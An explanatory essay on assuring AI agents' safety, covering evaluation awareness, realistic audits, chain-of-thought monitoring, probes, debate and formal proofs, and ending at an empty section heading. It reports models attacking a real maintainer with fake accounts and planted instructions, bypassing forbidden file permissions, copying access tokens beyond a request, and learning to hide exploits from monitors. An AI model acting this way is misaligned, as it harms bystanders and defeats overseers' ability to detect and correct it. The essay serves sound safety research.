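Models that spontaneously mention being tested tend to refuse more and get higher safety scores, according to research cited in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*. Recognising the test might not cause this difference, since an outrageous request both looks like a test and deserves a refusal. Experiments that change a model's internal signals of test awareness while keeping the request the same provide stronger evidence. Several have found that safety-related behaviour changes too, including how readily a model complies with harmful requests. Anthropic reported an effect of this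 kind in its April 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.7.

### A real person taken for a test character

Anthropic's Mythos 5 made the opposite mistake in July 2026, during an AISI cybersecurity evaluation. It attacked the maintainer of a public software project, who had nothing to do with the exercise. It submitted malicious code, created fake accounts to press for the code's approval, and planted hidden instructions for AI coding assistants. In its reasoning, it called the people it was attacking "personas".

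Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested whether better information would have stopped the attack. They took the summary of the model's earlier work from just before the attack and added as many as 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. They then let Mythos 5 continue with simulated tools that could not reach the internet. In separate runs, they asked the model directly about the maintainer and the limits of the task.

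After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would do harm and was out of bounds. But when it resumed the task, it attacked in every sample, even with all 16 additions. When a section with an instruction not to attack was then added, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. Six of the seven models compared frequently attacked in circumstances where they had said that an attack would harm real people. This gap between answers and behaviour depended partly on the wording of the question, and was clear in only three models when the question was simply whether the maintainer was real.

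A model can answer correctly in a short conversation and behave differently forty steps into a difficult task, so the bank should give little weight to an agent's assurance that it would halt on command.

Claude Opus 5.5 was the only one of the seven models that never attacked. Järviniemi and colleagues read its reasoning and think its better behaviour may partly come from suspecting an alignment test. They left GPT-6 Astra out of this comparison because it recognised the simulation too often for them to trust the result.

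They recommend that evaluators count bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model says it is in a simulation. Developers can't rely on a model to know whether it is in one, because Mythos 5 got this wrong when real people were involved. The recommendation may still be unfair to a model that correctly recognises that nobody can get hurt. It also makes such tests one-sided, because bad behaviour counts against the model while good behaviour in a recognised test counts for little.

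In the experiment, the warnings were in a summary of past work, but an operator would normally put them in the instructions, where a model might take more notice. AISI also switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber requests. The results are therefore better evidence of the models' tendencies than of how often customers would see such an attack.

### Making tests more realistic

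Developers often audit models with Petri, a tool in which one AI system, the auditor, tests another, the target, by playing the user and inventing the target's surroundings. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) uses extra computing power to make these scenes convincing. The auditor drafts four versions of each step. A copy of the target criticises whatever looks artificial, the auditor revises each version twice, and the copy chooses the most realistic one.

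Researchers measured the effect by showing the target model an audit alongside a real conversation and asking which was more realistic. If the model could not tell them apart, it would choose the audit half the time.

| Target model | Audit chosen, standard method | Audit chosen, after revision |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% |
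| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% |

All four improved, but none came near 50 percent, and Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 still picked out the real conversation more than nine times in ten. Ahlqvist and colleagues also ran the target inside the software that real coding agents use, so that its instructions and tools would match. In coding tasks this raised Sonnet 4.6's score from 9 to 21 percent, but Opus 4.8's only from 2 to 3 percent. Combining the two methods worked better than either alone.

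The revisions cost about as much as extending an audit from 30 to 235 auditor turns. Ahlqvist and colleagues found that longer audits uncovered worse behaviour but were less realistic. The revised scenes also drifted from what the test was meant to measure, especially when GPT-5.5 wrote the criticisms. Its criticisms took the test's purpose into account only 9 percent of the time, compared with 49 percent for Opus 4.8.

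Making the audits more realistic also changed their results. GPT-5.5 showed less worrying behaviour because the revised scenes no longer contained the blunt provocations that had triggered it. Sonnet 4.6 showed more, because it went along with harmful requests when the auditor hid them in routine work, although it had refused similar requests that were openly harmful in the standard audits. A ranking based on the standard audits would have partly reflected how models react to obvious tests.

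Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, start from a real coding session rather than an invented scene. They cut the session partway through, and an auditor continues it for up to three exchanges, steering towards a situation they want to test. In one situation, the agent's own password fails and a colleague's is in a nearby file. In another, the agent has to edit a file it lacks permission to change.

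A separate AI judge compared these continuations with other real sessions and judged the continuation more realistic 42 percent of the time. The original sessions scored 43 percent, and audits built from scratch with the same method scored 29 percent. Across 900 continuations, the three tested models voiced possible suspicion of a test five times, a lower rate than in the untouched sessions. The audits are also relevant to autonomy limits, because Kimi K3, a Chinese model, kept bypassing file permissions after the project's instructions explicitly forbade it, while the other two models stopped.

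This is the best evidence so far that testers can make a realistic test, but it rests on ten original sessions and fairly mild misbehaviour. The 42 percent figure isn't comparable with those in the table because a separate model was the judge, and the target itself might be better at noticing where the test joins the original session.

Developers can also monitor real use instead of running tests. OpenAI monitored its internal traffic and found that GPT-5.6 Sol had copied access tokens to another machine to restart a stalled job, although the user had only asked it to keep the job running. Such evidence shows behaviour outside the test directly, but it is available only after the behaviour has happened, and outsiders seldom have access to it.

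### Which result should trigger action?

Nobody knows at what score on a loss-of-control test a developer should have to add safeguards or hold back a release. Bengio and colleagues find it difficult to say how likely models must be to undermine control before compulsory measures are justified. They add that capabilities may interact, so evaluators might not notice when a model has crossed an agreed threshold.

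They name three things that would have to come together, which are the ability to undermine control, a tendency to use it, and surroundings that provide the opportunity. In simplified form,

P(loss of control) = P(able) × P(tries, if able) × P(succeeds, if it tries).

Capability tests estimate what an agent can do and propensity tests estimate what it tends to do, but the risk also depends on where it is deployed. Suppose an agent can copy itself to another server in 40 percent of attempts when instructed to. That is alarming if it manages a company's cloud accounts, but much less so if it answers customers' questions and has no way to rent a server. A threshold on the test score alone would be too strict for one of these uses or too lax for the other. It would make more sense to link the score to permissions, so that an agent scoring above a certain level could not hold credentials for renting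 servers.

Measurement error can also hide that an agent has crossed a threshold. If the threshold is 20 percent and an agent succeeds in 17 of 100 attempts, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 10 to 25 percent. Weak elicitation would mean the true rate is higher still. A cautious developer would act well below the threshold, but how far below depends on how much ability the tests missed, which the developer doesn't know.

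Casper and Mindermann describe assessing loss-of-control risk as more a matter of prediction than an empirical science. There are no cases of full loss of control to count, and the scenarios range from one runaway system to many, and from accidents to deliberate acts. Assessors therefore have to measure components, such as whether a model can replicate itself or resists shutdown, and then judge how they might combine. Casper and Mindermann think these tests provide early evidence about the components but don't show that today's systems could cause a full loss of control.

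They formed that view before the Hugging Face attack of July 2026, in which several of the components occurred together outside a laboratory. The incident fell well short of full loss of control, but assessors can now check their models against a real case instead of a thought experiment.

Companies can also change their thresholds. Casper and Mindermann mention that some have revised their safety frameworks after crossing earlier thresholds. This may be reasonable if the original threshold was set in the wrong place, which will sometimes happen while the field is still developing. But a threshold no longer commits a developer to anything if the developer decides what a result means after seeing it.

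### Can better test design solve the problem?

On the optimistic view, poor realism is largely an engineering problem. Lim and Neo's continuations were almost as convincing as the sessions they came from, and Ahlqvist and colleagues found that realism kept rising as they used more computing power. Their method also draws on the target model's own judgement, so a model that is better at spotting tests might also be more useful for disguising them. Evaluators can report how well a model recognises a benchmark alongside its score, as Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues suggest, so that readers know how far to trust the result.

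Better tests could also be much smaller. Kaur describes a hypothetical procedure that draws harmful behaviour from 90 percent of unsafe models and only 10 percent of safe ones. If it draws none from a particular model, that single result provides as much evidence as about 4,400 clean prompts from an ordinary benchmark for a 1-in-1,000 harm.

The main reason for pessimism is that each generation of closed models has been better at recognising tests, and the methods that helped most with Sonnet 4.6 did little for Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. AISI has already had to set aside results for GPT-6 Astra. Tests also need to put a model in situations that are rare in ordinary work, and that rarity can reveal the test. Ahlqvist and colleagues observe that realism usually conflicts with following the intended scenario.

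Both cases are plausible because they apply to different behaviours. A stop command in the middle of a task is an ordinary event. The bank could take real payment sessions from its records, continue them in a simulator and interrupt them at random points. The agent would have little reason to suspect a test, so I expect the results to keep predicting its behaviour in real use for some time.

It is much harder to find out whether the agent would disable its stop mechanism if it had the chance. The bank's records probably contain no such occasion, so a tester would have to invent one. A capable model might recognise an unguarded off-switch in the middle of an invoice run as a test.

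## Can a model's reasoning, its internals or an AI overseer supply the evidence?

A capable agent may behave well in a test because it recognises the test, so researchers also look for evidence beyond its behaviour. They can read the reasoning the agent writes as it works, examine its internal activity, or have another AI system judge what it did. All three methods have helped testers find problems. But a standard needs evidence that an agent is safe to leave running when these checks find no problem. That is harder to show, and so far none of the methods can show it alone.

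### How chain-of-thought monitoring works

A chain-of-thought monitor is usually a second language model that reads an agent's reasoning and flags anything suspicious. The software around the agent can then block the action, replace it or send it to a person. Suppose a fraudster hides an instruction in an invoice telling a bank's agent to pay a different account. The payment looks like any other, but the agent may write down its reason for making it. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of what models write in such cases: "I'm transferring money because the website instructed me to".

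They offer two reasons why the reasoning might reveal such things. The first is necessity, because a model has to write down its intermediate results to carry out a long enough series of dependent steps, much as a person doing long division has to write down the remainders. Nearly all frontier language models are Transformers, which pass information upwards through a fixed number of layers for each word or word fragment they write, and information from the upper layers can return to the lower ones only through the text. The second reason is propensity, since a model may tend to write out its reasoning even when it could complete the task without doing so.

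Necessity is the stronger basis for monitoring, but it covers only hard tasks and guarantees only that some of the reasoning is in the text. The incriminating part may be missing. The bank's monitor is therefore more likely to catch a long, careful plan to disable the stop mechanism than a simple failure to stop, because carrying on with the next payment takes no planning. Most of the failures that Biyani and colleagues recorded on programming benchmarks looked like simple failures to stop.

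### Faithfulness and monitorability

A chain of thought is faithful if its steps match the reasoning that produced the answer. Nobody can observe that reasoning directly, so researchers look for inconsistencies. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) lists several, such as a model changing its answer because of a hint in the prompt and then giving some other justification.

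In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) ran the hint experiment on 12 open-weight models. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions once without a hint and once with each of six kinds of hint, for a total of 41,832 runs. The hints included an answer suggested by the user, information hidden in the question's metadata, and clues about how the grader worked. Young then checked whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint in the 10,276 runs where the hint had changed the answer.

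The acknowledgement rate ranged from 39.7 percent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and depended more on the model's family and training method than on its size. Models that followed a hint appealing to consistency acknowledged it 35.5 percent of the time, the lowest rate for any type of hint. A keyword count found acknowledgements in about 87.5 percent of the reasoning texts but only 28.6 percent of the final answers, so a bank that kept the answers but discarded the reasoning would lose most of the evidence.

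These rates depend on how the cases are classified. When Young classified the same 10,276 cases in three ways, the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. For hints from the user, agreement between classifiers was as low as 0.06, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The ranking of models may therefore depend partly on which classifier is used. Korbak and colleagues also point out that simple question-answering tests can't show whether a model has to write something down or merely tends to.

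Monitorability is a more practical goal. It means that an overseer can detect the behaviour that matters, even if the reasoning is incomplete or partly invented. Young cites a study of logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged harmful hints 94.6 percent of the time but helpful ones less than 2 percent of the time. Much of its reasoning was unfaithful, but a monitor looking only for harmful influences would have done well. Conversely, everything a model writes can be true but omit the one fact the monitor needs.

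### Scoring a monitor

Most recent studies measure monitorability by giving a monitor a question with a known answer. The tester could hide an instruction in some of the bank's invoices, establish which payments it changed, and ask a monitor to identify them from the reasoning alone. A common score, which *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) defines plainly, multiplies two rates:

g-mean² = (share of real cases the monitor flags) × (share of innocent cases it clears).

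A monitor that flags 90 percent of the altered payments and clears 80 percent of the unaltered ones scores 0.72. One that flags everything scores 0, and one that decides by coin toss scores 0.25.

Other researchers use other formulas. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) scores a monitor by dividing the share of successful runs it attributes to an intervention by the smallest share the intervention could have caused, and caps the score at 1. If the intervention must have caused at least 40 percent of the successes and the monitor attributes 30 percent to it, the score is 0.75. On its own, this formula would give the maximum score to a monitor that attributed every success to the intervention. A standards committee would have to choose a formula before it could set a pass mark.

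A monitor with a good score may still raise too many false alarms to be practical. Suppose one payment in a thousand is bad, and a monitor flags 90 percent of bad payments and clears 99 percent of good ones, which gives it a g-mean² of 0.89. Among 100,000 payments, it catches 90 of the 100 bad ones and raises 999 false alarms, so only about one alarm in twelve is real. This would be tolerable if the agent could easily redo a flagged step, but probably not if a clerk had to investigate each one.

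Evaluations of this kind take a lot of work to build, so *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes two proxies that are easier to measure. Legibility is whether a reader can follow the reasoning, and coverage is whether the reasoning contains the steps needed to reach the answer. Any capable language model can grade both from a prompt. The proxies are useful for spotting a decline between model versions, but legible and complete reasoning can still give a false account of why the model acted.

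### Why training against a monitor can ruin it

Developers train reasoning models largely by rewarding correct final answers. If they don't grade the reasoning, training doesn't reward the model for making it look harmless. If they lower the reward when a monitor flags bad behaviour in the reasoning, the model can raise its reward either by behaving better or by leaving the bad behaviour out of its reasoning.

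A small calculation shows how the second can win. Say a training task pays 6 points for honest work and 10 for exploiting a flaw in the scoring, with a penalty of 10 whenever the monitor raises an alarm. The monitor catches openly described exploits 90 percent of the time and disguised ones 20 percent of the time. The expected rewards are then

open exploit: 10 − 0.9 × 10 = 1
honest work: 6
disguised exploit: 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 8.

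Training reinforces the disguised exploit if the model ever finds it. A better monitor or a heavier penalty could make honest behavior earn the most reward, but any penalty makes a disguised exploit earn more than an open one. Tegmark and colleagues described a programming model that followed this pattern and learned to disguise its plans.

Training pressure on the reasoning can also be indirect. Korbak and colleagues note that rewarding a model for agreeable answers may change its reasoning too, because the same weights produce both. Penalising long reasoning could remove steps a monitor relies on. Developers who use a monitor to find and repair flawed training tasks may, over several training runs, end up selecting for models whose exploits the monitor misses. Some forms of supervising the reasoning might still make models much safer, so Korbak and colleagues don't recommend a complete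 ban. They want developers to measure how much harder the reasoning becomes to monitor and weigh that against the benefits.

A standard could require developers to disclose whether any reward depended on the chain of thought. Nobody can reliably establish this by examining the finished model, so an inspector would need the training records.

### The decline with GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *Safety overview* for GPT-6 Astra (3 September 2026) reports that the model is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra is less likely to include incriminating information in its reasoning. When OpenAI told it to avoid detection, it sometimes succeeded.

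OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives the more detailed results. Monitors that read only the reasoning scored lower on Astra than on Sol at most lengths of reasoning. Most of the gap arose because Astra wrote less reasoning, and sometimes almost none. The gap narrowed when Astra wrote at length, though in a few tests it still justified an answer that the testers had influenced as if it had reached that answer independently. Monitors that saw only actions did better on Astra than on Sol, while those that saw everything generally did worse.

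Astra can also do more without written reasoning. OpenAI mentions AISI findings suggesting that the length of task a model can manage this way may have grown about tenfold. This weakens the argument from necessity, because the model now needs to write out its reasoning for fewer tasks.

OpenAI also measured how well Astra could follow instructions about its own chain of thought, such as using only lowercase letters or avoiding certain words. Astra succeeded in 60.9 percent of reasoning texts between 750 and 1,250 tokens (words or parts of words) long, compared with 16.1 percent for Sol and 1.7 percent for GPT-5.5. In the system card, OpenAI calls this ability "controllability", which is nearly the opposite of the usual meaning, because the model is doing the controlling. A high score is an early warning that a model might be able to reshape its reasoning for a monitor, but it doesn't measure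 how often the model would do so. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) compares 12 models and finds that the relationship between this ability and monitorability varies with the instruction and the evaluation.

The cause of the change is uncertain. OpenAI is fairly confident that it put no significant direct pressure on the reasoning during training, so monitorability may decline even when a developer follows the usual advice. It is also quite confident that changes in the model's design do not explain Astra's greater control over its reasoning. Fortune (2026) reported that safety experts were nevertheless alarmed by Astra's use of a looped Transformer, which runs information through the same layers repeatedly, allowing more computation between written words. They mainly worried that competitors would copy the design and extend it. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs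 a forecasting organisation, urged OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki to lead work on an industry-wide standard for monitorability.

OpenAI released Astra because it behaved better in other tests. In a simulation of 54,218 internal programming tasks, a monitor raised 34 serious flags for Astra and 73 for Sol. A model that is harder to monitor would also get fewer flags, which weakens the comparison. But for this to explain the whole difference, the monitor would have had to miss about half of the Astra cases that it would have caught in Sol. That seems unlikely because Astra's actions were easier to read than Sol's.

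Some evidence is reassuring. OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide the reasoning a task required inside innocent-looking text. In a test of sabotage done on request, a sensitive monitor with access to both reasoning and actions caught almost all of it. The danger therefore seems greatest for harmful acts that require little reasoning and look like honest mistakes, such as deliberately poor work.

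By publishing these results, OpenAI did much of what Korbak and colleagues had asked of developers, but there is still no threshold for how much monitorability is enough. Korbak and colleagues said in 2025 that nobody knew what level was sufficient. OpenAI now promises not to accept a further decline in monitorability beyond a limit unless it finds new ways to show that good behaviour generalises, but it gives no figure for that limit.

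A useful requirement would probably need two tests. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) argues that developers need to establish which dangerous things a model can do without its chain of thought. The bank's tester could turn off the agent's reasoning and see whether the agent could still get around the stop mechanism. If it could, a chain of thought with no sign of such an attempt would be weak evidence of safety. If it couldn't, she could measure how well a monitor catches attempts that need reasoning. She would have to repeat both tests for every new model, since so much changed between Sol and Astra.

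Researchers are also trying to reverse the decline. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) tests whether additional training can make three open-weight models easier to monitor. It uses three different monitors to check that the models haven't just learned to suit one of them. A standard would also need to use several monitors for this reason.

### Evidence from inside a model

As a language model processes text, it calculates long lists of numbers called activations at each layer. The simplest way to use them is a probe, a small classifier trained on labelled examples. An engineer at the bank's supplier could record the activations a from sessions in which the agent obeyed a hidden instruction and from sessions in which it didn't. She would then fit weights w and a constant b so that

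score = w · a + b

is high for the first group and low for the second. The classifiers in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* were of this kind.

A probe may respond to something that only accompanies the behaviour, such as odd formatting in the doctored invoices. Mechanistic interpretability is more ambitious. Researchers try to identify which internal patterns represent which concepts, then change a pattern to see whether the behaviour changes. This gives causal evidence, which neither a probe nor a transcript can provide.

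So far, this kind of evidence has been most useful for judging how far to trust other tests, as in the experiments that altered models' internal signals of test awareness. Developers who use interpretability in their alignment evaluations treat it as a supplement to other tests, and some also monitor a model's internal activity while it runs, according to Casper and Mindermann.

It is still unclear whether the sophisticated techniques are better than simple ones. Casper and Mindermann mention two kinds of competitor: simple methods that use a model's internals, such as a probe, and black-box methods, which use only the model's inputs and outputs. Suppose a detailed internal analysis catches 85 of 100 planted misdirected payments, and a cheap language model reading the transcripts catches 90 with the same number of false alarms. The internal analysis might still be worth paying for if it caught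 most of the ten that the language model missed. A fair comparison therefore has to report which cases each method caught.

Korbak and colleagues, citing Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, wrote in 2025 that many of the risks of capable agents would be much easier to address if people could interpret those agents. They also warned that turning promising results into reliable tools would take further research breakthroughs. Casper and Mindermann's edition of the Singapore Consensus was less hopeful than the 2025 one. They described the main goal of safety-focused interpretability work as finding out whether and how the new techniques have practical advantages.

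Others remained hopeful about interpretability in 2026. Young cites research that used probes to find information about an answer's correctness that was missing from the chain of thought, and suggests that interpretability may expose gaps that reading the chain of thought can't. After the results for Astra, OpenAI said it was investigating alternatives, including activation monitoring.

The disagreement is partly about what counts as success. A probe for one known behaviour can be useful even if no one understands the model, but a dependable general check for bad intentions would require much more. The evidence favours the more modest goal. OpenAI's interest in interpretability may be due as much to the decline of chain-of-thought monitoring, the main alternative, as to progress in interpretability itself.

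Even the modest goal raises problems for a standard. Engineers need labelled examples to train a probe, but they have hardly any real cases of an agent disabling its stop mechanism, and a probe trained on staged cases may learn to detect the staging. The tester also needs access to the activations, which developers of closed models normally don't share. After further training, the same activation values may mean something different. A standard could reasonably require testers to try the probe on planted cases that its builders had never seen, compare it with a transcript reader, and repeat the comparison for each version of the model.

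### Debate and nested oversight

In debate, one form of scalable oversight, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a weaker judge. If the bank's agent has written a 5,000-line program, an engineer might spend days reading it to find out whether the program could send a payment after a stop command. In a debate, the debater arguing that the program is unsafe has to point to the faulty lines, and the judge only has to check those.

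Debate works if false claims are easier to expose than to defend. It can fail if the two debaters cooperate to deceive the judge, or if one side is easier to argue regardless of which side is true.

In nested oversight, a trusted weak system oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of an even stronger one, and so on. The hope is that oversight can keep up with capability as long as each step is small enough.

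In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to estimate how often oversight by an AI would work. They had language models play four games in which a "Houdini" tries to defeat oversight and a "Guard" tries to prevent it.

| Game | The Guard's task | As models become more capable | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers identify one hidden enemy | Both sides improve, Guards faster | 13.5% |
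| Debate | A judge picks the correct side | Judges improve, debaters stay level | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Find a deliberately planted fault in a program | Both sides improve, Houdinis faster | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop a fictional AI from escaping its company | Guards improve, Houdinis stay about level | 9.4% |

The 51.7 percent for Debate is much less impressive than it looks, because a judge who picked a side at random would be right half the time, whereas random play would almost never win the other games.

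### From chess ratings to oversight

The gap is in Elo points, a rating system from chess. If the Guard's rating in a game is G and the Houdini's is H, the Guard's chance of winning is

p = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400)).

With a 400-point disadvantage, the exponent is 1 and p is 1/11, or about 9 percent. In chess, p is an expected score that counts a draw as half a win. The Wargames figure is close to 9 percent by coincidence.

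The 400 points in the table are a gap in general ability, measured by ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. Engels and colleagues modify ordinary Elo by giving each model two more ratings in every game, one as Guard and one as Houdini. They assume that a game rating stays flat while a model is too weak to play, then rises linearly with general ability, and levels off once extra ability no longer helps. A 400-point general gap can therefore become a larger or smaller gap in the game. For example, if Houdinis gained only half a point in the game for each general point, a 400-point general advantage would add 200 points to their game rating.

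The number of steps also matters, because nested oversight succeeds only if the Guard wins every time. Imagine a game in which ratings rise one for one with general ability, and a Guard has a 300-point advantage over a Houdini of equal general ability. The system at the top is 400 general points stronger than the first Guard. The formula then gives:

| Steps | General gap at each step | Chance of winning each step | Chance of winning all of them |
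|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 36% | 36% |
| 2 | 200 | 64% | 41% |
| 3 | 133 | 72% | 38% |

Two steps are better than one because each contest is much easier. A third step makes each contest easier still but adds another chance to fail. Without the Guard's 300-point advantage, the chance of success would be 9 percent with one step and about 6 percent with two, so dividing the problem would lower it. Engels and colleagues' estimates for their four games already use the best number of steps, and those estimates fall further as the overseen systems become stronger.

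Those estimates rest on several assumptions. Engels and colleagues tested only single steps and multiplied the results, which is valid only if the steps are independent. They told models to be deceptive instead of studying models that had become deceptive. The estimates also assume that the fitted lines continue beyond the models tested. The games are simple, and escaping in a story told by another language model does not show that an AI could escape from a real company. In Backdoor Code, more capable Houdinis did better because more of their backdoors worked, but the working ones were no harder to detect.

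So the percentages don't estimate the chance that a real overseer will fail, and the study is more useful for comparing oversight methods. It suggests choosing tasks where the Guard starts with an advantage and gains more than the Houdini as models improve. To use the method in a standard, testers would have to measure both sides' ratings on the actual task, such as finding planted routes around the bank's stop mechanism, and update them whenever a stronger model came out.

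Even a far better success rate might not be enough. Engels and colleagues point out that the chance of keeping control shrinks with every round of oversight. If each round had an independent 1 percent chance of failing, the chance of getting through 69 rounds without a failure would be about one half. For comparison, they cite a US requirement that nuclear reactors have less than a 1-in-10,000 chance of core damage per year.

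### The overseer is also unverified

In the calculation above, a system that has passed oversight at one step becomes the trusted Guard at the next. Nobody knows how to establish that it deserves this trust. Casper and Mindermann call this a core research gap, because the alignment of the AI overseers is unverified. If the bank uses one model to check its agent, it needs evidence about that model. It could get this evidence from a third model, but then it would have to verify the third model too.

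OpenAI has already used GPT-5.6 Sol to read Astra's reasoning in its monitorability tests, although it considers Sol less well aligned than Astra. A model answering a narrow question about a transcript has little opportunity to do harm, but Sol's mistakes still affected the results. In one test, people at OpenAI reviewed the monitor's misses and traced most of them to flaws in the evaluation, including disagreements between the monitor and the grader, rather than to hidden reasoning by Astra.

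Adding overseers helps less if they make the same mistakes. Two monitors that each miss 10 percent of bad payments will both miss only 1 percent if their errors are independent, but the full 10 percent if they miss the same ones. Models from one developer probably share much of their training, so a standard that called for two overseers would also need to require testing how often they fail on the same cases.

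Testers can check an overseer without relying on another overseer by planting violations they already know about. By the earlier calculation, an overseer that catches all of 300 independent planted cases probably misses fewer than 1 percent of cases like them. This is good evidence that the overseer is competent but weaker evidence that it is honest, since it might recognise the planted cases and behave differently on real ones.

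Verdicts in the chain can also be checked against human judgment and ordinary records. The bank's ledger shows whether money moved after a stop command, and a clerk can read a random sample of the transcripts that the overseer approved. A standard could require developers to report which model checked which, how many of each model's verdicts people reviewed, and how often the reviewers disagreed with them. These checks work only where a person or a record can settle the question, but developers most want AI overseers for questions that people can't settle themselves.

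## Can proof, numerical bounds or a safety case give strong assurance?

Tests, monitors and AI overseers can all miss a situation in which the bank's agent would carry on after a stop command. A mathematical proof can cover every situation, including those nobody has thought of, as long as the mathematics describes the real system correctly. Some researchers want developers of advanced AI to supply such proofs, or at least numerical limits on the risk. Others would accept a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

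### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, describe a family of methods with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier checks the system against the specification and produces a certificate that other people can audit. The result has the form

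if the world model is right, P(system violates the specification) ≤ ε.

With a complete proof, ε is zero. A weaker method might establish only that ε is one in a million.

Without a world model, a verifier can only check how a system's outputs relate to its inputs. It could show that the bank's agent never writes an account number that isn't on the approved list. To show that money never reaches a fraudster, it would also need a description of who controls those accounts and how a fraudster might get onto the list.

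Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing alone will never give strong assurance. ChatGPT went through months of detailed evaluation, and users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. They compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a deeper theory of engineering later brought the rate below 0.4 percent per decade. Nobody yet has a comparable theory of how trained models behave in new situations.

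They grade each part by how much safety it would provide. For example, an automated tool that is certain to try every possible input eventually gets only a middling grade as a verifier if nobody can tell how many inputs remain. A strong guarantee requires at least a figure for how much is still untested. The top grade goes to a proof short enough for people to read and check.

### What engineers could prove about the five-second halt

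The bank's agent reaches the payment system only through control software, and engineers could write a specification for that program:

for every possible sequence of requests from the agent, once a valid stop command has arrived, the software forwards no further request.

A proof of this would cover all sequences, including those from a model that is trying to escape. The engineers wouldn't need to predict the model's behavior, because the proof would assume it might send any request at any time. The proof would also cover the contract's phrase "whatever task it is doing", whereas test halts can only support a claim about the sampled tasks.

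The five seconds are harder to prove. The time to halt is at most

T ≤ d + c + r,

where d is the time the command takes to reach the control software, c is the time the software takes to act on it, and r is the time that requests already sent take to finish. With a model of the processor, engineers could prove that c never exceeds 0.2 seconds. They would have to assume the other two figures, say one second for the network and three for the payment system, which gives 4.2 seconds. If the payment system slows down one afternoon and takes ten seconds, the halt could take 11.2 seconds even though every line of the proof is still correct.

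The proof also covers only what passes through the control software. Suppose the agent emails a clerk before the stop, asking him to pay an urgent invoice by hand, and he pays it after the stop. The agent's plan has gone ahead even though the software met its specification. To rule this out, the engineers would need a world model that includes the clerk. They also can't prove that the language model would yield to a stop command, because they have no precise description of "yielding" for such a model and no practical way to check it for every input.

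Even the software proof depends on the hardware, and attackers have broken into some formally verified systems by exploiting the hardware's physical properties. To address this, Dalrymple and colleagues propose a hierarchy of components with proofs that go down to the physical level, and a protocol guaranteed to reveal failure or tampering. They consider building AI hardware with a provable remote kill switch one of the easier tasks, because it needs no complicated specification.

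### Verified software so far

The best practical evidence comes from HACMS, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA. Its teams used formally verified components such as seL4, a microkernel (the small core of an operating system). Ammann reports in *Safeguarded AI*, the 2026 statement of a British research programme, that these components withstood sustained attack by testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter. Engineers have also built mathematical models by hand for aircraft controllers and self-driving cars, where they know or control the surroundings.

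These successes are encouraging for the bank's stop mechanism, which is the same general kind of program. They provide much less evidence about the agent, because people wrote seL4 to a specification, whereas a language model gets its behaviour from training.

Verification can handle some neural networks, especially those that control machines. One method uses a Lyapunov function, which assigns a number V(x) to each state x of the system. If V is lowest at the desired state and falls at every step,

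V(next state) < V(current state),

then the system keeps moving towards that state, much as a marble rolls to the bottom of a bowl. Finding such a function for a network that balances a power grid may be very difficult, but checking a proposed function is much cheaper. Researchers can therefore train a second network to find one and keep the checker small. This requires equations for how the grid moves from one state to the next. An agent that writes emails and programs has no such equations.

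### The Safeguarded AI programme

Dalrymple also directed the Safeguarded AI programme at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a UK government agency. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme had £59 million in funding. It began in mid-2024 and was meant to show that frontier AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees. Its founders hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a verified "gatekeeper".

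In November 2025 ARIA cancelled the part of the programme meant to develop specialised AI systems. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general frontier models would probably acquire the necessary abilities anyway, and that he would more likely than not have chosen none of the applicants. ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for this work to tools for writing and checking proofs.

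In May 2026 Ammann, the new director, said the programme would change again, to concentrate on making society more resilient, because international agreement on a gatekeeper had become "less likely" to come in time. This work starts with cybersecurity and ends in 2027. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall for the internet connections of power grids, water systems and air traffic control. In a funding call that closed in July, ARIA asked researchers which security-critical systems they could verify today. It expected to fund only a few projects from a later rolling call.

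The retreat from the gatekeeper was based on a judgement about politics and timing, so it isn't evidence that the mathematics failed. But because of it, the programme's early results will probably help with the software around the bank's agent and reveal little about the agent's own decisions.

### Have AI-written proofs made verification cheaper?

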